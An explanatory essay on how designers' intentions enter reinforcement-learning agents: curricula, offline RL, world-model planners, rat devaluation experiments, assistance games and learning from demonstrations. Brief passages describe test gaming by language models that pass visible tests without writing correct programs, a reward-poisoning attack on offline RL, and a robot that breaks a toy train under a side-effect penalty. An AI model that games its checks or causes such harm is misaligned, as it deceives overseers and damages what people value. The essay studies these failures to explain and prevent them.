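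Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it can end with any policy within 0.02 of the best, it can produce the corner-seeking mouse. If 90% of the levels are distinguishing once the mouse is in use, its average loss could be as high as 0.9. In general, this can happen whenever the share of distinguishing training levels is no greater than the shortfall allowed in training. The theorem shows that such a mouse is possible, but not how likely it is.

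The proposed remedy is to train the agent on the levels where it has the most regret, meaning its return falls furthest short of the best possible return. A level generator searches for high-regret levels, the agent trains on them, and the process repeats. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the generator supplies more of those levels without anyone having to specify that corners are the problem.

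In the ideal case, this guarantees the right goal. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret down to 0.02, the mouse's return in any level is at most 0.02 below the best possible, however rare that level was in training.

The generator has to choose mazes with high regret, not just low reward. If walls completely surround the cheese, every policy earns 0, so the maze teaches the mouse nothing. A generator that looked for low reward would keep choosing such mazes. Looking for high regret rules them out, because their regret is zero.

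Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. With ordinary random sampling, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games unless about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough, so Langosco and colleagues' 2% is not a general rule. One regret-based generator stored high-regret levels and replayed them. A more advanced one also made small random edits to them. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels. The editing generator succeeded in all three games with as few as 1 distinguishing level in 100,000, provided that it was given the exact best return for each level.

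In most real tasks, nobody knows the best possible return, so the practical version of the method estimated it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom happened on a high return when chests were scarce, so the estimates were too low and the regret looked small. With these estimates, the editing generator did worse than random sampling.

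People also limit which levels the generator can produce by deciding what it can change. If it can move cheese but can't add a vase, the mouse will never learn anything about vases. When the training levels included no exceptions, replaying them didn't help, and editing them helped only if the edits could create exceptions.

The method also relies on the reward being correct in the rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be in practice. Designers have probably thought least about those levels. If the reward function has no penalty for breaking a vase, a generator that adds vases will only train the agent further to ignore them.

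For language models, training problems take the place of levels. If every programming problem in training comes with tests that cover everything the user wants, a model that tries to pass the tests will earn the same reward as one that tries to write a correct program. To separate them, developers need problems where an incorrect program can pass the tests shown to the model, and a reward that also depends on hidden tests.

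### What comes first

A curriculum is the choice and order of the situations an agent trains in. The order matters because reward can reinforce only behavior that the agent already sometimes produces.

Suppose the cleaning robot lives in a row of ten rooms, with crumbs in the last one, and has exactly ten steps per episode. It has to move right nine times and then vacuum. If it picks one of its three actions at random at each step, it succeeds about once in 59,000 episodes. Now suppose the designers start it in the last room, and move the starting point back one room whenever it has learned the current task. At each stage, it needs to discover only one new action, which takes three attempts on average. If one success is enough to learn an action, it can learn the whole route in about 30 episodes. The reward function is the same in both cases, but without this curriculum the robot will probably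 never receive a reward.

Training levels that vary in difficulty can partly serve as a curriculum, even if no one plans their order. CoinRun's levels vary so widely that the easier ones give an agent something to learn from early in training.

The order of training situations can also affect which of two equally rewarded behaviors an agent adopts. Suppose two equally long routes lead to the study, and one passes the room where the baby sleeps. The designers block that route for the first part of training, so the robot learns the other one. After they open the blocked route, both earn the same return, so a method such as REINFORCE with a baseline gives the robot no systematic push to change. Designers without a baby would have had no reason to block the route. But order conveys a wish only weakly, because if the route past the baby were one step shorter, the reward would favor it and the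 robot would switch with enough exploration.

### What a trainer's choice of lessons reveals

A teacher's choice of lessons also reveals something about the final goal. If a teacher keeps setting exercises about bags and yellow rooms, a human pupil will guess that the exam involves them too. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues set out to build algorithms that "decode the trainer's intent" from the situations a trainer selects, as well as from rewards and punishments. Their user study fixed the tasks in advance, however, so it tested only the feedback.

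In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2018), eighty people recruited online chose lessons for a simulated dog in a house with colored rooms. The dog had to work out the meaning of the command "move the bag to the yellow room", which was not available as a lesson. Participants designed sequences from 94 other tasks, such as moving to the yellow room or moving a bag somewhere else. A program gave the dog its rewards and punishments, so the participants contributed only the choice and order of lessons.

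Each person designed a first and a final curriculum, for a total of 160. In 72.5% of these, more than half of the commands mentioned a bag or the yellow room, compared with 55.8% of randomly generated curricula. The dog needed less feedback to learn the final task after the human curricula than after the random ones, but the human curricula took more feedback in total.

Peng and colleagues then changed the learner so that it treated the choice of lessons as evidence. Before the final task, it counted which concepts had appeared most often and gave more weight to interpretations that included them. If the command could mean any of ten things, and six of them involve the most frequent concepts, the algorithm multiplies the initial probability of each of those six by 0.14 and of each of the other four by 0.04. This raises the probability of the six relative to the other four by a factor of 3.5.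 With this change, the dog needed less feedback after the human curricula, even when 20% of the simulated trainer's feedback was wrong.

This learner considers possible goals, plans for each of them, and uses feedback to identify which goal the trainer has in mind, so it isn't model-free. A Q-learner could practise the same lessons and learn from the rewards in each, but it has no way to infer why the trainer chose them.

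### When the situations are recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't visit anything outside a fixed set of recordings, so the choice of situations is especially important. As described earlier, Li and colleagues found that such agents often behaved well when the rewards in the recordings were zero, random or reversed. They give these scores for an algorithm called ATAC on the hopping robot, on a scale where an expert scores about 100:

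| Source of the recordings | Score of the recorded behavior | Plain copying | True reward | Zero reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| One half-trained policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| A mixture of policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |

The agents trained on the half-trained policy's recordings with zero or reversed rewards stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, although the robot in those recordings fell after 457 steps on average. For agents trained on the mixture, the true reward made a large difference.

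Li and colleagues prove that an algorithm with enough of the pessimism described earlier in effect solves the problem

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le 0$$

Here V is an expected discounted total, r̃ is the reward in the recordings, correct or not, and c is 1 for any action that the recordings don't contain in that state and 0 otherwise. The constraint requires the agent to stay in recorded situations indefinitely. If r̃ is zero, every policy that satisfies the constraint is equally acceptable, so the result depends on what kinds of behavior can satisfy it. With the half-trained policy's recordings, these are mostly ways of hopping without falling. With the mixture, the result depends more on the reward.

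A small grid world shows how this differs from copying. The agent has to reach a key without touching lava, and a recording stops early if the agent touches lava. The learner subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action that appears n times in the recordings, so an action recorded once gets ten times the penalty of one recorded 100 times. It also assumes the worst about anything beyond the end of a recording. It reached the key with any of the three wrong rewards, while an agent that copied the recordings failed. The copying agent chose actions that were common in its current state without considering whether they led to a place where the recordings stop.

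Information about the true goal also entered these experiments in less obvious ways. Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for the strength of an algorithm's pessimism and kept whichever scored best on the true task. For the wrong-reward runs, they also deleted the moments when the robot fell, because otherwise falling would have counted as familiar behavior. In some robot-arm tasks, they ended each recording at success and marked that state as final, which the algorithm treats as a state where it can safely stay forever. Without that change, successes and failures would all have lasted 500 steps, and the data generally would have had no useful bias.

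Designers can use this effect deliberately. Li and colleagues took recordings from 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks, deleted every step marked unsafe, and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. These performed roughly as well as the best specialised safety algorithms, and in about half of the tasks the agents stayed within the benchmark's safety limit. In tasks that involved moving in circles, however, they exceeded it by a factor of two to six. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn that if recordings reflect a social bias, such as gender or racial bias, changing their rewards may not remove it.

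### Later tests of the survival instinct

The effect depends heavily on the algorithm. Li and colleagues found that CQL, a popular method, scored 81.4 on a two-legged walking task with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) reports that, for cars that must brake for pedestrians, zero reward labels hardly affected the BPPO algorithm but did much more harm to CQL and IQL, another common method. The paper's explanation is that CQL and IQL build each value estimate on other estimates, so errors from the wrong labels can accumulate.

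Deliberately misleading rewards also do more harm than zeros or random numbers. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) describes an attack that looks for good and bad policies covered by the recordings, then changes the rewards to make the good ones look bad and the bad ones look good. A pessimistic agent will still stay close to the recordings, but it will imitate the bad policies in them. The attack worked against several leading algorithms in most tests, even with limits on the change to any one reward and on the total change.

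Other researchers now use wrong rewards to check their data. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies how to learn a reward function from human preferences, trains agents on zero, random and reversed rewards before using a dataset. If these agents do well, the dataset is unsuitable, because a good score on it would be weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

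Where reward does matter, it may matter only in some of the recorded situations. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) considers designers who can label only part of their recordings with rewards. It divides the agent's possible shortfall into a part due to the recordings, which labels can't fix, and a part due to uncertainty about the reward. To reduce the second part, the designers should ideally label the situations that the best policy would visit. They don't know that policy in advance, so the method estimates which situations currently look valuable and chooses uncertain ones that lead to them. In tests on several kinds of task, it performed well with fewer labels than competing methods.

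## How does intent enter an agent that plans with a world model?

A simulated mouse lives in a maze with one junction. The left turn leads to cheese, with a reward of 10, and the right turn leads to water, with a reward of 5. After the mouse has trained for a long time, the designers decide that cheese is worthless and set its reward to 0.

Suppose the mouse plans with a world model, and the designers edit the reward function it uses to score its predictions. It predicts cheese on the left and water on the right, scores them 0 and 5, and turns right on its next run. A Q-learning mouse with a step size of 0.5 still has an estimate of 10 for turning left. It has to turn left twice and receive a reward of 0 each time, which lowers the estimate to 5 and then to 2.5, before its estimate for turning right is higher.

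Telling the Q-learner about the cheese wouldn't help, because its table stores only totals. Suppose the 10 came from cheese worth 6 and a warm nest worth 4. If the cheese is now worth nothing, the correct value is 4, but nobody could work that out from the 10 alone. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, give this as the reason that a model-free learner can't use news such as a blocked road. It has to experience the change directly.

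### The same test in rats

Psychologists call this test *outcome devaluation*. They train hungry rats to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing, for example by injecting the rats with a drug that makes them ill after eating it. They then offer the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats can't learn anything new about its value. Rats with moderate training now press much less, but rats with extensive training keep pressing even though they no longer want the food. Similarly, people who have moved house sometimes take the turning to their old address when they are deep in conversation.

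*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that moderately trained rats plan, while extensively trained rats rely on stored values like those in Q-learning. On this account, the brain runs both systems and uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of scarce experience, so the brain relies on it early in training. But each further step of planning adds error, so after long practice the stored value tends to be more reliable, especially for actions far from the reward. Consistent with this account, rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stop pressing a lever for spoiled food even after extensive training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex keep pressing even after moderate training.

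Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which both systems seem to operate within a few seconds of each other. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When they were full, the rats still pressed the lever but were much less likely to pull the chain afterwards.

### Predicting an outcome and valuing it

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, ran a harder test. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. After at least 50 rounds of this, the rats turned away whenever the lever appeared. The researchers then injected them with drugs that produce a craving for salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the lever came out again, without any salt water. The rats went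 straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They still ignored another lever that had never predicted anything, so the drugs hadn't made all levers attractive.

A stored value can't explain this, because every encounter with the salt had been unpleasant. A world model learned from those encounters can't explain it either. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that no branch of such a model would have ended in "nice saltiness". The rats could predict salt from experience, but the judgement that salt was now good had to come from somewhere else.

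Rats do worse with thirst than with salt deprivation. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the researchers later tested the rats while they were thirsty, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever.

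Byrnes suggests that inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem contain rules such as "salt is good when the body lacks it". These circuits receive predictions of what is about to happen, but the predictions fade quickly with delay and distraction. The salt came the moment the lever went back into the wall, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press the lever, walk to a flap and open it before they could drink, so the relevant prediction may never have reached the inborn circuits. This is a hypothesis about brains, but an artificial planner also needs its predictions to reach whatever scores them, and it needs a scoring rule that is right for the situation it meets.

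### Between a table and a plan

An agent doesn't always need to plan in order to revalue things at once. *Reward Bases* describes a learner that keeps a separate value for each kind of reward and adds them up with adjustable weights:

$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

If the mouse stores cheese and water separately, setting the weight for cheese to 0 is enough to make it turn right. The model fits recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning about reward. After researchers devalued one reward, the dopamine response to the lever that predicted it was already lower on the first trial, before the animals had received any more of that reward. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that the response to a food signal dropped in rats that had eaten their fill, without any new pairing of the signal with food.

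The *successor representation*, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, is more general. The agent learns how often it will visit each state, and keeps this separate from what the states are worth:

$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,s')\,R(s')$$

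The symbol **1** equals 1 when the agent is in state s′ at step t and 0 otherwise, so M is the expected number of future visits to s′, with later visits weighted less. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* notes that an agent can learn M by trial and error, with an update much like the one in Q-learning. Yet the agent responds to a new reward function almost as fast as a planner. Without discounting, the mouse's table has one visit to the cheese after a left turn and one visit to the water after a right turn. With the new rewards, the left turn is worth 0 and the right turn is worth 5.

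But M records visits under the old policy. Suppose the left arm forks again, with the cheese down one branch and juice worth 7 down the other. The trained mouse always took the cheese, so M has no visits to the juice. When the cheese's value drops to 0, the mouse values the left turn at 0 and goes right for 5, while a planner goes left for the juice. Changing the maze causes a similar problem, because M is out of date until the mouse has walked the new route. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, which applies these theories to autism therapy, therefore predicts that a learner that uses M will respond to devaluation at once in well-practised sequences but not in recently altered ones.

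### Editing the objective after training

A planner with a reward function R, a world model and a planning depth of H steps typically looks for the actions that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1} R(\hat s_t) + \gamma^{H}\, \hat V(\hat s_H)\right]$$

Here ŝ_t is the state it predicts for step t, and V̂ estimates the reward that comes after the last predicted step. AlphaZero learns such an estimate because it can't search to the end of most games. Drummond and Niv mention that expert chess players similarly judge mid-game positions by features such as control of the centre.

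The designers can edit R quickly, but V̂ was trained on the old rewards. Suppose the cheese is four steps away and the mouse plans three steps ahead. The plan doesn't reach the edited reward for cheese, and V̂ still assigns 10 to the end of the left-hand plan, so the mouse sets off to the left. One step later the cheese is within range and scores 0, but V̂ still gives the squares next to it their old values. The mouse may loiter in the corridor, like the sated rats that pressed the lever and didn't pull the chain. To avoid this, the designers have to retrain V̂ or let the mouse plan all the way to the cheese.

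Some agents with world models don't plan when they act. Dreamer, a family of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns a world model and then trains a policy on imagined runs inside it. If the reward function changes, the policy needs more training, which can also use imagined runs.

An edit is also limited to things the model represents. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of a game or task that only has to predict rewards, values and good moves. If vases never affected the reward, the model may not represent them, and then a new penalty for broken vases would have nothing to apply to. Dreamer's model also learns to reconstruct what the agent sees, so it is more likely to represent vases.

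### Showing the planner a goal

Designers can do without a reward function and give the planner a picture of the result they want. V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers then trained a version of it on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. This version predicts how a camera image will change when the arm moves. Given a photograph of the goal, it searches for the actions that minimise

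$$\lVert \hat z_H(a_1,\dots,a_H) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert$$

where ẑ_H is the network's internal description of the predicted final image and z_goal is its description of the photograph. Arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data could pick up objects and put them down this way, without any reward for the task. For longer tasks, people supplied photographs of intermediate steps as well.

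A photograph can convey wishes that nobody thought to write down. If the cleaning robot's owners photograph the study when it is clean, the picture includes the intact vase, so a plan that breaks it will end further from the goal. But the picture also includes details the owners don't care about, such as the position of the curtains and the afternoon light. How much a moved chair counts compared with a few leftover crumbs depends on how the network represents images, which the owners didn't choose. The picture also shows only what is in the frame at the end of the task, so a robot that breaks a vase in the hall on its way to the study can still match it perfectly.

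### Rejecting plans

Because a planner predicts outcomes before it acts, designers can have it discard any plan with an unacceptable outcome and choose the best of the rest. This makes it possible to express some of the wishes that no ordinary reward function could. The robot's owners wanted as many crumbs picked up as possible, with no more than one complaint a day from the neighbours. A planner can apply that rule directly:

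$$\max_{\text{plan}}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{crumbs}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{complaints}] \le 1$$

In the earlier example, the planner picks the quiet routine if the robot works every day and the loud one if the robot has half its days off, as the owners would want. A planner can also enforce "you should always be able to return to the start" by searching for a way back from each state it predicts. If a flat has a new ramp, the planner will find it as long as the ramp is in its model.

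The check depends on accurate predictions. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it gets all of a 100-step plan right only about 37% of the time. Searching through many plans makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans would break the vase and the model overlooks the damage in 1% of them. About ten bad plans then pass the check, and if going through the vase is quicker, they will score higher than the safe plans and the planner will choose one of them.

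The designers also have to name what is unacceptable. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by penalising side effects in general. Shah and colleagues, whose vase and apple-tree tests came up earlier, compared two such penalties in planning robots. One penalised any difference from the starting state. With this penalty, a robot in a room with a toy train running around a track immediately broke the train to keep it in one place. The other penalised making states of the world harder to reach, and with it the robot didn't break the train. But when the train needed a new battery and the specified reward didn't include keeping it running, the robot didn't replace the battery under either penalty, because using up a battery also counted as a side effect.

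### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

Shah and colleagues' own method tries to work out which side effects people mind. When a robot arrives in a home, people have been acting there for some time, and the way they left it is evidence of what they care about. The algorithm considers possible reward functions for a person, Alice, each with its own weights θ. For each one it works out how likely Alice would have been to leave the home in its current state, s₀:

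$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{possible pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

It assumes that Alice usually chose actions that served her preferences, and it adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the observed state. The robot then plans with a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the one its designers specified.

An intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose she has crossed the room ten times and half of the shortest routes go through the vase. If she didn't care about it, the chance that it survived is 1 in 1,024. If she did, it would almost certainly be intact. A robot that starts out undecided should now be about 99.9% sure that she cares. A carpet doesn't provide this evidence, because it looks the same whether or not anyone minds walking on it.

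In the tests, the robot went around the vase and left the toy train alone. When one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, it inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and delivered the remaining battery. It failed when a vase stood on its own route but far from any route Alice would have taken, because the intact vase gave no evidence of what she wanted. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting position, the robot considered more possible pasts, including some in which she would have passed the vase, and it avoided the vase.

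The robot's conclusions depend on how long it thinks Alice has been at home. Two apples in a basket suggest that she likes apples if she has had only a few minutes to pick them, but that she hardly cares if the robot assumes she has had 100 steps. Overestimating the time does less harm to inferences about what to avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is better evidence that somebody was being careful.

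The method also needs a model of how the world works. A robot that doesn't know dust settles by itself might conclude that Alice puts it on the shelves because she likes it. Shah and colleagues supplied this knowledge and the list of relevant features by hand, which they call unrealistic. Later work replaced the given dynamics with learned models and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it. Even with a perfect model, an algorithm that looks for the results of human effort will miss some preferences. For example, people want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there. The inferred reward also mostly favors leaving things as they are, while the specified reward usually calls for some change, so somebody has to decide how to weigh the two.

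### Planning for a goal that only the user knows

In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The assistant treats the person's actions as evidence about the reward and plans under the remaining uncertainty.

Suppose the cleaning robot finds papers on the study floor. It assigns a 70% probability to their being rubbish, which would make removing them worth 1, and 30% to their being important, which would make removing them worth −10. Removing them has an expected value of 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, and leaving them is worth 0. If asking the owner always gets a correct answer but reduces the value by 0.1, asking is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the robot asks without needing a separate reward for asking. But if it assigns a 99.9% probability to the papers being rubbish, removing them is worth 0.989 and asking only 0.899, so it removes them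 without asking. If that confidence comes from a faulty model of its owner, the robot lacks the uncertainty that was supposed to make it careful.

For a long time, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny environments. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues presented AssistanceZero, which works in a version of Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the reward, and a search like AlphaZero's uses these predictions to decide how to help. In a study with human players, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings.

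After training, the assistant in such a game infers the current goal from the user's behavior. But its designers still supply the range of possible goals and a model of how people act on them. If that model leaves out mistakes, the assistant can't distinguish a player who digs a hole by mistake from one who wants a cellar.

### When the planner learns its reward function too

The designers of the planning mouse in the opening example could edit its reward function. MuZero and Dreamer usually have to learn one. They receive rewards from the environment, as a Q-learner does, and train part of their network to predict them. The planner then uses these predictions to score imagined outcomes.

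The chain from the designers' wishes to the finished agent is the same as for a Q-learner, except that the weights now include a world model and a reward predictor. Planning only processes what the weights already contain, so by the data-processing inequality it can't add information about what the designers want. If the reward depended only on crumbs, the agent may predict in detail how the vase will shatter and still not count it against a plan. If the vase never appeared in training, the predictor's score for a broken vase depends on how the network happens to generalise.

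### Finding "human welfare" in a learned model

The designers could discard the learned reward predictor and write an objective in terms of the world model. This is easy with the robot's floor plan, because somebody labelled the study, but a learned model describes the world in thousands of unlabelled numbers. Even if some combination of them tracks whether the people in the flat are well, the designers have to find it before telling the planner to maximise it.

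They could show the model labelled examples, such as recordings of people who are well and people who aren't, and train a small network to tell them apart from the model's internal numbers. This brings back the earlier problem of the crumbs in the study. "These people are well", "these people are smiling" and "a person would label this recording as *well*" may fit every example equally. A planner that searches for the highest-scoring states strongly tends to find ones where some of these descriptions are true and others are false. More examples might resolve the ambiguity for a concept like "vase", but for human welfare, people would disagree about the labels.

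Nobody has a general solution. Byrnes, who argues for making reward function design its own research field, cites this as one reason to doubt that inferring people's preferences will be enough for very capable agents. On Byrnes's account of the brain, evolution faced a similar problem. Inborn circuits can't refer directly to concepts that an animal learns during its life. They get only narrow, inflexible information about the animal's understanding of the world, through a limited set of learned predictions. Those predictions were enough to make salt attractive to rats that had never needed it, but they didn't make the thirsty rats press the lever for sugar water.

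### Reading the objective or sampling it

The planning mouse could change direction at once because its designers could edit its objective and it could apply that objective to any outcome it predicted. Planning alone wouldn't have been enough. Suppose the mouse works like MuZero and the designers change only the reward that the maze gives out. The mouse still predicts a reward of 10 for cheese, so it plans a route to the cheese and follows it. It has to receive the new reward, perhaps many times, before the prediction falls below 5.

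A model-free mouse can do better if it has access to the reward function. If a Q-learner keeps a record of its past runs, as many practical versions do, the designers can change the recorded reward for each visit to the cheese from 10 to 0 and run the usual update on two of those visits. The estimate for turning left falls to 5 and then to 2.5, so the mouse turns right on its next run without having tasted the worthless cheese.

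## How does intent enter through human demonstrations?

The owners of the cleaning robot could also do without a reward function and drive the robot around the flat by remote control. Each recorded run is a *demonstration*, a list of the situations the robot was in and the action the owner chose in each. The simplest way to learn from such recordings is *behavior cloning*, which adjusts the policy's weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

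$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The sum runs over every situation and action in the recordings and has no reward term. If the owner moved right from the hall in 48 of 50 recordings, the best fit gives that move a probability of 0.96.

A demonstration can carry far more bits than a pass/fail reward, including information about wishes that nobody would have thought to write down. The owners steer around the vase, wait for the cat to move, stay out of the study while the baby sleeps, and never tip over the dustbin. A policy cloned from their demonstrations gives a low probability to anything they never did in similar situations, including behavior to which a reward function would give no value because its designers forgot about it.

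No Markov reward can express the rule that an agent must keep to the same side in two corridors, with either side acceptable, but demonstrations can convey it. Suppose the demonstrator keeps left in both corridors in half of the recordings and right in both in the other half. A policy with memory of the first corridor will learn to pick a side there at random and keep to it in the second. A policy without memory will pick a side at random in each corridor and so break the rule half the time.

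But the recordings don't show which habits matter. If the owner stays close to the left wall only because the remote control has a short range, the robot will stay close to it too.

### When reward for winning is enough

Games make it easier to measure what demonstrations add, because everyone agrees on the score. Strong play doesn't require demonstrations in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess or Go. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that an agent can learn these games through *self-play*, training against copies of itself, without knowing how people play. With a sound method, self-play converges to a strategy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent, as long as the game is balanced.

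Cooperation removes this guarantee. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers and score 1 point if they choose the same one. Two agents that train together will settle on a lever and score 1 every time, but agents that trained separately will probably have settled on different levers, so pairs of them average 0.1. The reward is the same for all ten levers, so an agent can't learn from it which one strangers will choose. Bakhtin and colleagues make the same point about language, noting that a self-play agent that could talk to its partner would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

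### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders simultaneously, and each player's units can support other players' moves, so players need help from their rivals. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they have to signal through their moves.

Bakhtin and colleagues compared agents with and without human data. DORA learned from self-play alone, starting from random weights. It had been superhuman in a two-player version of the game. Diplodocus also trained by self-play, but on each turn it looked for a policy π that maximises

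$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

Here u is the expected reward, τ is a clone of human play, and the second term is the KL penalty from earlier, this time for departing from human play, with λ as its strength. Diplodocus used a small λ for its own moves but assumed that the other players might stay closer to human habits. (Both agents look one turn ahead, so they aren't strictly model-free.)

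In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six anonymous people, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points. DORA averaged 13%, slightly less than an equal share of one seventh. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people, but its lead over DORA is clear. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

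Starting from human play wasn't enough. Another agent started with the clone's weights and then trained by ordinary self-play. It scored 15% against a mixed group of programs, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for Diplodocus. Without the penalty, training for reward gradually moved it away from human play.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They build five colored stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can spend tokens on hints about color or number, and the third wrong card ends the game.

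Experienced players infer much more from a hint than its literal meaning. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) examines 425 online games between people and calculates how likely each played card was to fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. The actual failure rate was 26.2 percentage points lower than this calculation predicted. The players' choices failed 5.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% if they had always played the card that looked safest on the literal evidence. These players came from a site whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players probably rely on conventions less.

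Self-play agents also develop conventions, but different ones. Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained agents that averaged 23.97 points when playing with themselves but 2.52 with agents from separate training runs. One agent would hint a particular color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner would read it as "play your second card". Twenty members of a board game club averaged 9.15 points when paired with a leading self-play agent.

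The same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by *other-play*, which randomly relabels the colors for each partner during training so that arbitrary color codes stop working. Other-play uses no human games, but its designers have to specify that the colors are interchangeable, which builds in some information about what strangers can be expected to agree on.

A more recent comparison separates agreement among AI agents from agreement with people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built human-like test partners by cloning 101,096 two-player games. Cloning alone coped badly with unfamiliar situations, so they added self-play with a penalty for departing from the clone. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, then tested other agents with these partners and with a bot that follows players'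 published conventions:

| Agent | With itself | With separately trained copies | With human-like bots | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Program written from the conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Self-play with extra randomness, imitating the program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

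Agents in the second row cooperate almost perfectly with one another but badly with human-like bots. For the third row, the language model GPT-6 Astra read a description of human conventions and wrote a program that plays by them. Agents in the last row had the same training as those in the second, plus a term for matching the program's moves, and they score about ten points higher with the human-like bots. The demonstrator here was a program, and the human conventions came from the text description used to write it.

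For results with real people, we have to go back to Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They cloned about 240,000 human games and then trained an agent with a version of Q-learning that picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \lambda \ln \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s)$$

Suppose two moves have values of 20.0 and 20.2, and people choose the first move 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 19.93 and 19.74, so the agent makes the usual human move. If the second move were worth 20.5, its total would be 20.04 and the agent would choose it. Human habits therefore change the agent's choice only when the moves' values are close.

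With search added, this agent averaged 17.18 points with 56 players of mixed skill. The same players averaged 14.54 with human experts they didn't know. A simpler agent, trained for reward with the clone as its partner, scored 16.73, which is too close to 17.18 to show that either agent was better. Expert players still scored higher with other experts (23.14) than with the first agent (19.29). The experiment didn't include an agent trained by self-play alone.

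### What copying gets wrong

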